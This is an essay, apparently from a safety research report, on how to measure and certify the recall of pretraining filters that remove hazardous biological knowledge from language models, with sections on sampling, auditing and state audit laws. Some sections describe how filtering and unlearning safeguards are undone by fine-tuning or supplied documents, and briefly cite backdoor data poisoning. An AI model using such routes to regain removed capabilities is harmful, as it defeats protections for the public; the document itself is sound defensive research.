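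*Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) shows the same weakness in a related problem, where a dataset records only some of the correct labels for each item. The researchers estimated recall by weighting each recorded label according to its probability of being recorded. The estimates varied too widely to be useful in a simulation once that probability fell below 0.4, and they were too variable to be meaningful on three large real datasets. The 0.4 limit doesn't apply directly to a training corpus, where the sample is larger and the developer sets the probabilities, but a weight of 74,000 causes the same kind of instability.

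### Letting a language model read the sample

O'Brien and colleagues said they did not measure recall on the corpus because labelling is difficult. A language model could make labelling much easier. Their documents average about 1,200 tokens, so having Llama 3.3 70B read 1.1 million of them would take roughly 0.6% of the computation used to train one of their models, which is less than they used to build and run the two-stage filter. An expert could then recheck the documents the model marked as targets. If the model wrongly marked one harmless document in 1,000, the expert would have about 1,100 false alarms to read. That would take 55 hours, compared with 56,000 hours to read all 1.1 million documents.

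Targets that the language model fails to recognise remain an unresolved problem. Llama 3.3 70B would be an especially poor choice to validate this filter because it also selected the keywords. If it fails to identify a technique as dangerous, the technique's name won't be on the blocklist, and the model may then label documents about the technique as harmless.

Language models can miss far more records than they wrongly include. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports an audit of labels that the language model Qwen had assigned to LinkedIn records. A blind reading of 350 records found 62 that Qwen had missed and 8 that it had wrongly marked. With an added rule about location, the audit found 28 misses and 12 false positives. These rates don't carry over to biological threats, because the records have nothing to do with them. But adding the rule changed the balance of errors considerably,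 so a developer would have to measure a labeller's accuracy again after every change of model or instructions.

Experts would have to measure the miss rate on documents like those in the null set, which again means finding rare targets. One partial remedy is to use several language models from different developers and send a document to an expert if any of them marks it. This would catch some mistakes that a single model makes, but not those that all the models share.

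### What developers have disclosed

Many of the largest AI companies say they filter their training data. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google among those that do, and Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use at least basic filtering for safety. Much less information is available about how well the filters work. O'Brien and colleagues looked at statements by the same four companies and found none that explained precisely what the company had filtered, how much it had removed or how it had evaluated the results. Their survey is from August 2025, so it doesn't cover the documents these companies published with their 2026 models.

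That same month, Anthropic released more detail in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which tested six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful examples by answering questions from WMDP and harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used one that scored 0.94.

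An F1 score doesn't determine recall. If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An F1 of 0.94 is consistent with any recall from about 89% (if precision is perfect) to 100% (if precision is about 89%). At 89% recall, the classifier would miss about one in nine harmful documents.

The synthetic test also predicted performance on real text poorly. When Chen and colleagues added the classifier with the highest F1 score to their filter as a second check, the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real training documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also read some of the documents that their filter had flagged and found the kind of information they wanted to remove, which supports the filter's precision but not its recall.

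Other projects have published checks with the same gap. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an audit of a safety classifier that scored web documents for harm. Of 975 documents the classifier had rated as severe, the audit confirmed only 2.7% and found 61% to be benign. The false positives included safety data sheets and source code, so a developer can't treat the number of flagged documents as the number of targets found. The researchers audited only documents that scored 3 or more, and they state that the audit therefore doesn't measure how many harmful documents scored lower.

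| Source | Target of the filter or classifier | Published check | Random sample of unflagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Proxy knowledge about biological threats | Blocklist recall of 98% on papers and rewrites | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons of mass destruction | F1 of 0.94 on synthetic documents, and a reading of flagged samples | None reported |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Harmful web content in general | 2.7% of 975 documents rated severe confirmed | No |

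Some developers filter out other kinds of content. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the Beam language model removed sexual content and sensitive personal information, and planned to add detection for individual harms later. A company's general statement that it filters harmful data therefore doesn't establish that it tried to remove dangerous scientific knowledge.

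Completeness is easier to define for models trained on biological sequences than for models trained on text, because sequences are catalogued by taxonomy and web pages have no similar catalogue. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) excluded proteins by taxonomic rules, with some manual corrections. Anyone with the same database can check whether a given sequence falls under such a rule, but it remains uncertain whether the database labels are correct and whether the rule covers everything dangerous.

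Developers have some reason to be discreet about what their filters catch. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the project by one of the organisations behind it, explains that the researchers could be fairly open because the knowledge they filtered was only a proxy. Even so, they didn't release the documents they removed. A company that filters truly dangerous text would have to be more careful, since examples of what its filter missed could help someone find that text. But it could publish the results of an elusion test without revealing any hazardous content, because they consist of a few numbers, such as the size of the null set, the number of documents sampled and the number of targets among them.

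## Does finding most of the hazardous documents remove the capability?

An elusion test estimates how many target documents remain in the training data, but it can't show what a model learns from them. Recall counts every document equally, whether it contains a rare laboratory protocol or is the thousandth news story about the same outbreak. A filter with 99% recall misses 1% of the target documents, but in practice the share of the capability that remains can be much larger or much smaller than 1%.

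### What filtered models still know

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, changing only the filter, and tested them on four-option biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they used two harder versions. The first has 868 multiple-choice questions and leaves out those that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The second is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the researchers give the model each option separately and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Random guessing scores about 25% on either version.

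EleutherAI's published description of its unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, gives scores for 15 of the 18 models in the set. These models include the one trained with the loosest filter, which removed only 0.94% of the main corpus. The middle filter in the table uses the same two stages as the loosest but a much lower cutoff.

| Filter on main corpus | Filter on final training stage | Multiple choice | Cloze |
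|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Loosest | Loosest | 38.02% | 29.37% |
| Middle | Strictest | 36.75% | 25.19% |
| Middle | Middle | 35.25% | 25.74% |
| Strictest | Middle | 33.99% | 26.77% |
| Strictest | Strictest | 35.37% | 24.44% |

With this many questions, each score is uncertain by about three percentage points, which is too uncertain to rank the four stricter combinations. The loosest filter lowered the cloze score by 7 points, while the strictest lowered it by 12 and removed nine times as much of the main corpus. Much of what the cloze test measures therefore seems to come from the documents the classifier was most confident about.

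These scores don't show how capability changes with recall, because O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure any filter's recall on the corpus itself. Testing all the filters on one labelled sample, as described earlier, could provide those recall estimates.

Even with the strictest filter, multiple-choice scores stay well above 25%. Test-taking skill probably explains part of this. The final training stage included Flan, a large collection of instruction tasks. In the unfiltered model, that stage raised the multiple-choice score from 38% to 43% but left the cloze score at 36%. In the model with the strictest filter, the multiple-choice score rose by two points while the cloze score fell by one.

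A cloze score near 25% is better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, but it is an average, so it can miss knowledge of a few questions, which might be the ones that matter. A model that could reliably answer 20 of the 1,076 questions and guessed the rest would score about 26.4%, which is too close to 25% to tell apart from pure guessing.

A low score also doesn't prove that the developer removed the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues started with the unfiltered model, which had trained on every target document in the corpus. They applied circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity, along with a form of adversarial training. The cloze score fell to 24.44%, the same as with the strictest filter.

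### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text, can show whether knowledge is missing or only hidden. O'Brien and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models with circuit breaking soon recovered their biology scores. They couldn't have learned the answers from Wikipedia text on other subjects, so the knowledge must still have been there. The filtered models didn't improve, which suggests that they had learned little of what the test covers from the documents the filters missed.

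O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the scientific papers behind WMDP's questions, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered baseline. They describe the filtered models as resistant, but don't expect that resistance to hold against unlimited amounts of good data. The fine-tuning takes only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They argue that obtaining the text would be harder for an attacker, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

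This attack also gives a rough idea of how much missed documents might matter. If an elusion sample of 29,000 documents contained no hazardous ones, up to about 39,000 could still have been missed in the corpus. At the corpus average of 1,200 tokens each, that is 47 million tokens, or about a sixth of the text used in the attack. Misses on that scale would probably not bring the model back to the baseline on this test. The comparison is crude, though, because the attack used papers chosen by experts and put them all at the end of training, while missed documents would be scattered among 500 billion other tokens.

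Even perfect recall wouldn't stop a model from using hazardous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstract, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. A chatbot with a search tool could therefore explain a dangerous page that its developer had removed from the training data. The researchers point out that a person could read the same page unaided, so the chatbot may add little.

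Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. In other studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on such knowledge. If this hypothesis is right, recall matters only for hazards that a list of documents can capture.

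### Leaving a known share of the targets in

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missed documents more directly, using a target they could identify perfectly. They had a language model translate a collection of simple English children's stories into Spanish, then trained a 64-million-parameter model on both versions and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The English text had 466 million tokens and the Spanish had 718 million.

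The researchers labelled only some of the Spanish stories as targets. They call the unlabelled share the "undiscovered forget percentage", which is 100% minus recall. To simulate a filter, they removed the labelled stories and trained a model on everything else. They then measured forget loss, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting Spanish text it hasn't seen.

Forget loss fell quickly once the filter missed even a few stories. A filter with 99% recall still let through about 7 million tokens of Spanish, enough to make the model clearly better at Spanish than one trained with a perfect filter. A model learns the most from the first examples of a language, because common words and basic grammar appear in almost any story.

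Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern when they filtered medical text. They reversed some of their classifier's labels, so that the filter kept some medical text and removed some harmless text. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, while further increases mattered less.

The Spanish filter and the loosest biology filter missed different kinds of text, which can explain why their results seem to conflict. A model learns as much Spanish from a story the filter missed as from one it found. The biology filter left in the documents that its classifier scored lowest, which probably contain less of the relevant biology. Capability may fall faster than recall rises if a filter first finds the documents with the most relevant content. If the documents it misses have as much relevant content as those it finds, 99% recall may remove much less than 99% of the capability.

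### Training missed documents into a removable part

Shilov and colleagues wanted a method that would still work when the list of targets is incomplete. Instead of discarding the labelled targets, they train on them in a way that confines the knowledge to one part of the model and later delete that part. They call this selective gradient masking. In the Spanish experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 2,048 units in another component. What happens during training depends on how they have labelled the text:

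- For a labelled target, the model processes the text normally, but the update changes only the reserved part.
- For text they are confident is harmless, they switch the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
- For unlabelled text, training proceeds normally and can change the whole model.

At the end, they set the reserved part to zero.

Although unlabelled Spanish could in principle teach the whole model Spanish, most of the learning happens in the reserved part. The labelled stories have already made that part good at Spanish, so the model uses it to process any further Spanish. Cloud and colleagues, who proposed an earlier version of the method in 2024, called this absorption.

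To check the explanation, Shilov and colleagues fed test stories to a trained model with the masking turned off. Relative to their size, the reserved parameters received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. The other parameters received updates of similar strength from both languages, which doesn't fit the explanation as well. The researchers suggest that an update's direction may matter as well as its strength.

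They measured how much Spanish escaped into the rest of the model by comparing it with ordinary training:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would give the same forget loss in ordinary training}}{\text{undiscovered Spanish tokens}}$$

A filter has a leakage of 1, because the model learns from every missed token as it would in ordinary training. Masking had a leakage of about 0.007 when 20% of the Spanish was undiscovered, because the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but its Spanish was only as good as ordinary training on 965,000 Spanish tokens would have made it.

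Multiplying leakage by the undiscovered share gives the miss rate of an equivalent filter, here about 0.13%. Masking with 80% recall therefore left the model knowing as little Spanish as a filter with 99.87% recall would. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was undiscovered. Even with leakage of 0.02, masking with 60% recall would match a filter with 99.2% recall.

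Masking therefore needs only enough examples to establish where in the model the knowledge will be stored, whereas a filter needs every target document. But masking makes training less efficient. With 1% of the Spanish undiscovered, the masked model finished training about as good at English as the filtered model had been 80% of the way through.

### How far the Spanish result carries over

The experiment's conditions favour masking because the missed Spanish looks just like the labelled Spanish. Real filters tend to miss documents unlike the ones they find. If a developer labelled only formal scientific papers, a forum post describing the same procedure in slang might not activate the reserved part, and the rest of the model could learn from it.

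A second experiment used more realistic labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, relying on Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They compared masking with a weak filter that removed only biology articles, and with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. For each subject, they calculated how much less computation an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss:

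| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Strict filter | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |
| Masking | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. The filters improved general knowledge because the researchers kept the amount of training fixed and replaced the removed articles with more text on other subjects. The biology test consisted of articles that the same classifier had labelled as biology, so it could not measure what the model had learned about biology that the classifier fails to recognise.

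When fine-tuned on biology, the masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens to match the unfiltered model, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method, needed only 13 million.

These models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. The models were too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP, so the researchers measured loss instead, which may not reflect what a model can do. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but that trend may not continue in models thousands of times larger.

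Spanish is also an unusual stand-in for hazardous content. It made up about 60% of the training tokens, and almost any Spanish text teaches some Spanish. A dangerous procedure might appear in only a handful of documents, each describing a different part. Missing 1% of those documents might remove most parts entirely but leave one fully described. The rapid fall in forget loss is therefore better evidence about broad skills than about rare facts.

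### Would a larger model need fewer misses?

A larger model might learn the same thing from fewer documents. Shilov and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues' 2025 study of data poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to a training corpus to plant a chosen behaviour. The number of documents the attacker needed stayed roughly constant as models and their training sets grew.

If the same were true of hazardous knowledge, recall would have to rise with the size of the corpus. Suppose that 1,000 missed documents are enough to teach a model the hazardous knowledge and that one document in 10,000 is a target. A corpus of a billion documents then contains 100,000 targets, so a filter needs recall above 99% to miss fewer than 1,000. In a corpus of 10 billion, it needs recall above 99.9%. By the rule of three, ruling out 1,000 misses would take a sample of 3 million documents with no targets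 in it for the smaller corpus and 30 million for the larger one.

But backdoor attacks are weak evidence about how models learn facts. In a typical attack, every poisoned document teaches the same simple association, such as producing nonsense after a trigger phrase. The attacker can choose a phrase that appears nowhere else, so no other text teaches the model a different response. Hazardous documents, by contrast, differ from one another, contain errors and often assume background knowledge. A fixed number of them may teach a short fact but not a long procedure.

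Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite for a broad subject. They filtered medical text out of the training data for models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Larger models trained on more text, so their training data presumably included more medical passages that the filter had missed. Even so, the gap in medical performance between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. The largest model trained with their best filter performed about as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation.

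That figure involves some extrapolation, because the largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest. It is also a relative measure, so a large filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still be better at medicine than a small filtered one. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much more capable models learn dangerous skills from the few examples that a filter misses.

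### Passages that document recall overlooks

The factor of 7,000 comes from removing individual tokens. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, the largest model learned as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The document filter was less effective even though its classifier had a higher F1 score (0.94) than the token classifier (0.89).

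The two scores measure different things. The document classifier can be right to label a farming article as non-medical even if the model learns some medicine from the article's paragraph on food poisoning. The French quotations in GPT-2's English documents are a similar case.

The classifiers' different cutoffs may explain part of the difference, but on a smaller model token filtering kept its advantage across a range of cutoffs. A developer who reports recall should therefore say how much hazardous text a document must contain to count as a target. If the definition covers only documents mainly about the hazard, even 100% recall could leave many hazardous passages in other documents.

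### What a model can work out for itself

In a 2024 paper, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that removing listed data doesn't remove what a model can infer from the remaining data. A model learns general patterns and combines them. Suppose a developer deletes every document that describes a dangerous procedure but keeps the chemistry textbooks that explain each reaction in it. A capable model might still reconstruct the procedure. Reviewing more documents wouldn't solve this, because the forget set is already complete and the textbooks don't belong in it.

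Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related problem with their filter. Their classifier detects text that contains medical knowledge, but they want to remove text that improves medical ability. They cite earlier work by Grosse and colleagues, which found that some text can influence an ability without containing the relevant knowledge.

A developer could respond by widening the definition of a target. The strict Wikipedia filter did this by removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology. The model became only slightly worse at biology than under the weak filter, but the loss in the neighbouring subjects rose from 7% to 67%. A model that small probably can't infer much, however, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a stronger model could deduce from the chemistry articles.

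Models trained on biological sequences provide some evidence that knowledge can survive filtering. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that dangerous knowledge was easily restored or, in some cases, had not really been removed. This might be because viruses share many features, so a model can learn them from related sequences left in the data. The problem may be less severe in text if a hazard depends on an arbitrary detail, such as an exact temperature, that can't be worked out from general principles.

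### Counting by importance

Recall can be adjusted to give more weight to the documents that matter most. If $w_i$ is the importance of document $i$, $S$ is the forget set and $S^{\text{full}}$ is the set of all target documents, then

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, S \cap S^{\text{full}}} w_i}{\sum_{i \,\in\, S^{\text{full}}} w_i}$$

Ordinary recall is the special case where all weights are equal. A developer can also divide the targets into subtopics, such as the steps of a procedure, and calculate recall for each.

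Suppose a procedure has five steps and a corpus contains 10,000 target documents, each describing one step. A filter finds all 9,900 documents about the first four steps but misses all 100 about the fifth.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Document recall | 99% |
| Weighted recall, with each step counting equally | 80% |
| Weighted recall, with the fifth step counting for half | 50% |
| Lowest recall for any step | 0% |

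Whether this is dangerous depends on what else the model has learned. If the first four steps appear only in the documents the filter removed, the model has learned one step of five and can't explain the procedure. But if those steps are standard laboratory techniques, it can learn them from textbooks that remain in the corpus. The fifth step would then be the only real obstacle, and removing 9,900 documents would have achieved almost nothing. Weights should therefore reflect how hard a step is to learn elsewhere, and experts should set them before anyone knows which documents the filter missed.

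Rathi and Radford suggest the less subjective approach of estimating how much each piece of training data influences the capability and filtering on that basis. The same estimates could serve as weights, but repeated content makes them misleading. If five pages describe the same step equally well, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each appears to have no influence, even though removing all five could eliminate the capability. No fixed set of weights can capture this, because the importance of each page depends on whether the others are still there.

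A stricter measure would count a step as removed only if the filter has found every document that teaches it. Search researchers, however, usually define subtopic recall as the share of subtopics for which a search has found at least one document. That suits a reader who needs one good source on each subtopic, but a developer has to worry about any source the filter missed. If a step appears in 50 differently worded documents and a filter has an independent 99% chance of catching each, the chance that it catches them all is about 61%. Exact copies are less of a problem, because a filter that gives identical text the same score will find all of them or none.

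Measuring recall by subtopic also takes much more reading. To show with 95% confidence that a filter catches at least 90% of the documents about the fifth step, a developer would need a random sample of 29 such documents, and the filter would have to have caught all 29. Only one target in 100 concerns that step, so the developer would have to find about 2,900 targets by random sampling. If one document in 10,000 is a target, the developer would have to read about 29 million documents.

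Experiments could show which steps need the highest recall. A developer could train several small models, each with the documents about a different step left in its training data, and test whether each one learns that step. A step that a model learns from a few documents needs nearly perfect recall, but much lower recall may be enough if the model fails to learn the step from thousands. The results would apply only to models of similar size, since a larger one might learn from far fewer documents.

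## What could an auditor certify about a forget set?

A developer who wants outsiders to rely on its filter needs an independent auditor to state how much the filter may have missed. Sampling can support such a statement if the auditor words it carefully. The example below uses the sizes of O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus and loosest filter, but the sample results are invented.

### A model certificate

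| Clause | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The main training corpus, version 4, identified by the attached file hashes: 409.5 million documents before filtering |
| Target document | Any document with at least one passage that matches the restricted definition, version 3, which the auditor approved before sampling; borderline passages count |
| Sampling frame | Every document in the corpus, including those the filter removed; the auditor checked the list against the training records |
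| Sample | Random draws of 1,000 removed documents, 10,000 that the blocklist flagged but the classifier returned, and 30,000 that the blocklist never flagged |
| Labellers | Experts who did not know where any document came from; they recognised 260 of 300 known targets mixed into the sample |
| Recall | At least 95%, with 95% confidence |
| Missed documents | At most 106,000, under the same 95% confidence |
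| Not covered | The final training stage, images, text that users or search tools supply, and anything the model can infer from harmless documents |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Without hashes and training records, a developer could have one corpus audited and train on another. Legal protocols offer little help, because Grossman and Cormack assume in their model protocol that someone has already established that the collection is complete.

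The two limits come from these results:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Targets in sample | Limit on targets in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 3.85 million | 1,000 | 600 | At least 2.15 million |
| Flagged but returned | 30.65 million | 10,000 | 4 | At most 36,000 |
| Never flagged | 375 million | 30,000 | 0 | At most 49,000 |

The last two groups together could contain about 85,000 missed targets if the labellers recognised every target they read. They recognised 260 of the 300 known ones, which supports a rate of at least 80%, so the auditor divides 85,000 by 0.8 and gets about 106,000. Recall is then at least 2.15 million out of 2.256 million, or 95%. The auditor allows a 2% risk of error in the limit for unflagged documents, 1% in each of the other two limits, and 1% in the labeller test. Those risks add up to 5%, so the whole statement has 95% confidence.

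A developer would naturally prefer to publish the best single estimate of recall from the same data, which is 99.5%. That estimate is calculated as if the unflagged group had no targets because a sample of 30,000 contained none, but the sample could have missed some.

The labeller test is the weakest part of the calculation because the auditor has to use known targets, which are probably easier to recognise than the ones a filter misses. If the experts recognised only 20% of the missed targets, the upper limit would rise to about 420,000 and the lower limit on recall would fall to 84%.

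The certificate doesn't support the claim that "the hazardous knowledge has been removed." That claim includes no corpus, definition or margin of error. It also describes the model, whereas the auditor has examined only documents. Even "we found 95% of the hazardous documents" goes too far. Grossman and Cormack warn lawyers that nobody can guarantee this, because a confidence level applies only to an estimate of a particular quantity from a particular sample.

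### Borrowing from legal practice

In litigation, a court order or an agreement can fix the sample sizes, labelling rules and recall formula before anyone sees a result. An auditor can do the same by depositing the protocol with a third party. The protocol also limits how many tests the developer may take, so that the developer can't repeat the test until it passes.

The definition of a target is harder to settle. In a lawsuit, the requesting party writes the request and argues about its scope, but a developer might write the definition used to judge its own filter. Suppose the four missed targets in the example were all forum posts that described a technique informally. If the definition covered only technical papers, none of them would count, and the limit for that group would fall from 36,000 to about 14,000 without any change in what the model learned.

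An auditor can copy blind labelling from the *Broiler Chicken* protocol. Grossman and Cormack also propose a stronger check, though they said in 2020 that nobody had used it yet. Two equally qualified teams label the same sample, and the auditor treats one team's labels as the standard. If the review scores at least as well against that standard as the second team does, the review was as good as having people read everything.

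For a hazard filter, a second team would help show how many apparent misses are disagreements about the definition, and it would also double the reading. A filter that matches human readers meets the courts' standard, because courts already accept human review, but it could still leave far too much hazardous text in the corpus.

Sampling both selected and unselected documents also carries over, but the usual sample sizes don't. Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling 1,600 of the documents that the software excluded. If none of those is relevant, they conclude that at most 0.23% of all the excluded documents are. This limit is slightly higher than the rule of three gives because they use the upper end of a two-sided interval. For 375 million documents, 0.23% is about 860,000.

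When relevant documents are rare, Grossman and Cormack suggest searching the excluded documents for kinds that the review might have overlooked, much as a financial auditor picks out suspicious transactions. An expert could likewise search a training corpus for slang names, translations or old terms for a hazardous technique. This may find documents missing from the forget set that a random sample would almost never include, and a single one disproves a claim of completeness. But finding none doesn't put a limit on how many remain, so the certificate should report these searches separately.

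Grossman and Cormack also distinguish testing a tool beforehand from validating a particular review afterwards, and say that neither can replace the other. The 98% recall that O'Brien and colleagues measured on labelled papers is a test of the tool, but an auditor's certificate requires validation of the particular review.

### Disclosure without an opponent

In litigation, the opponent who receives the validation results wants to win the case, so it has a good reason to look for mistakes.

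An AI audit usually has no opposing party with a reason to look for missed documents. The people a dangerous model might harm don't know who they are, and the developer normally chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator could appoint a second team whose only task is to find missed documents, and pay that team the same amount whatever it finds.

The second team would have to read hazardous text, and copies of it could help someone cause the harm the filter was meant to prevent. Privileged documents in litigation, such as a client's letters to a lawyer, are a partial precedent. Under the model protocol, a party can withhold these but must still count them as relevant when it estimates recall. An auditor could similarly withhold the hazardous text and publish counts that include every hazardous document, but outsiders would then have to trust the labels.

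The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to whatever materials they reasonably need, but lets a developer restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read the materials on its premises. A second team could relabel the sample under the same conditions.

Courts use proportionality to decide how much error is acceptable, but there is no agreed value for the harm an incomplete forget set could cause. The Illinois act's threshold for catastrophic risk provides a rough scale. It is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Reading the sample in the model certificate would take about 2,065 hours and cost about $103,000 at $50 an hour. The expense would be justified if it lowered the chance of a $1 billion loss by about 0.01 percentage points, but nobody knows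 whether it would.

A court can reopen a document review, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies, as O'Brien and colleagues note, citing the *International AI Safety Report*. An open-weight developer would therefore need the certificate before release, and preferably before training, while it can still fix the filter easily.

### Two filters as a check on each other

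An auditor might hope to avoid some of the reading by using two filters as a capture-recapture pair, estimating the total number of targets from the overlap between what they find. The two stages of the O'Brien filter look like a ready-made pair, but the classifier reads only documents that the blocklist has flagged. Every target it finds is therefore one that the blocklist also found. If the blocklist flagged 5,000 targets and the classifier confirmed 4,000 of them, the formula would give

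$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 4{,}000}{4{,}000} = 5{,}000$$

The blocklist would appear to have missed nothing, however many targets it had really missed.

The developer could instead run the classifier on the whole corpus. But O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist from papers on the proxy knowledge and trained the classifier on expert-labelled examples of the same knowledge, so both could easily miss documents unlike those examples.

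Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 targets, of which 6,000 resemble the seed documents, the examples used to build both filters. Each filter finds 95% of those 6,000 but only 10% of the other 4,000. Within each group, one filter's misses are independent of the other's.

| | Like the seed documents | Unlike them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Found by filter A | 5,700 | 400 | 6,100 |
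| Found by filter B | 5,700 | 400 | 6,100 |
| Found by both | 5,415 | 40 | 5,455 |

The formula gives a total of about 6,821 targets. The filters together found 6,745, so their combined recall appears to be 99% when it is really 67%. By this estimate the filters missed 76 targets, but they actually missed 3,255.

Suppose the developer replaces filter B with filter C, built from forum posts and informal notes, which finds 40% of the first group and 70% of the second. Filters A and C have only 2,560 targets in common, so the estimated total rises to about 12,390, and combined recall appears to be 71% when it is 87%. Understating recall is the safer error, but estimated recall could again be too high if some targets resembled neither set of seeds.

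The auditor can use filter C to put an upper limit on filter A's recall without assuming independence. Filter C found 2,640 targets that filter A had missed, so filter A found at most 6,100 of the 8,740 known targets, and its recall is no higher than 70%. A different second filter can therefore prove that the first is incomplete, but if it finds nothing new, that is much weaker evidence that the first is complete. In both cases, experts must first confirm the targets, because filters also flag harmless documents.

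Grossman and Cormack avoid the independence assumption when they compare two reviews. They sample 600 documents from each of four groups: those both reviews selected, those only the first selected, those only the second selected, and those neither selected. The last sample directly estimates what both reviews missed. For a hazard filter, rarity is again a problem. Even if 30,000 draws from 400 million unselected documents contained no targets, that would be consistent with up to 40,000 missed targets. An auditor could not tell from that result whether 76 documents were missing, as in the first estimate, or the true 3,255.

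### Evidence about the corpus or tests of the model?

A regulator that can test the model might reasonably ask whether a recall bound is worth estimating. The argument for the bound is strongest when the bound is part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. There, the bound supports the claim that only a limited number of targets entered the training data. It doesn't have to prove that the model is safe, but experiments then have to show what a model learns from that many targets.

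For example, the developer could leave 106,000 known targets in a smaller model's training data and test whether that model acquires the capability. The auditor can also establish the bound before an expensive training run, and later training that only hides what a model has learned can't change the bound.

This argument depends on the experiment's results applying to the full-sized model and on the missed documents resembling the planted ones. In the example, 106,000 documents of average length would contain about 127 million tokens, roughly two-fifths of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used to teach their filtered models biology. With a bound that loose, the safety case would rest mostly on the experiments.

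The opposing argument is that tests of the model should replace the recall bound, because only the model's capability matters. Higher recall doesn't necessarily make the public safer, since the 1% that a 99% filter misses may teach the procedure, and the model may be unable to use the 40% that a 60% filter misses. Tests can also detect knowledge that a model inferred from harmless textbooks or learned from data outside the audited corpus. O'Brien and colleagues relied on such tests to judge their filter.

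But testers also have a sampling problem. If a model fails all of 300 questions chosen at random from everything an attacker would need to know, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it can answer at most 1% of such questions. Testers can't draw that sample because nobody has a complete list of that knowledge. They write questions about the hazards they have thought of, which are probably the same ones a filter's designers thought of.

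The case for doing both is that each method can detect failures that the other can't:

| Failure | Random sample of 30,000 unflagged documents | Tests of the model |
|---|---|---|
| The filter missed 40,000 documents on a topic that the test leaves out | About a 96% chance of including at least one | Would probably miss it |
| The filter missed 10 documents about a rare procedure | Less than a 0.1% chance of including any | Could detect it only if a question covers the procedure |
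| The model worked out a procedure from textbooks | Can't detect it | Could detect it |
| The developer trained on documents outside the audited corpus | Can't detect it | Could detect the resulting knowledge |
| Later training hid knowledge that the model still has | Could show that targets stayed in the corpus | Might miss it without fine-tuning |

The first row is the best reason to sample the corpus. A whole category of missed documents is large enough for a random sample to reveal, and finding it can lead the testers to write new questions. The two methods together are not enough for the second row, because neither is likely to detect a rare procedure that nobody thought to ask about.

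If a regulator could require only one kind of evidence about a finished model, tests that include fine-tuning would be a better choice than a recall bound, because they give direct evidence of what the model can do. A recall bound is most useful before training, or when a developer wants credit for the filter itself.

### What the new state laws require

Illinois and California both passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but neither requires a developer to measure a filter's recall.

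California's SB 813, approved on September 9, creates a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require developers to hire one or undergo an audit. Applicants for designation propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so one could propose a recall test for forget sets. However, the designation criteria refer to risks from "an AI system or model in operation", which suits tests of the model better than tests of a forget set.

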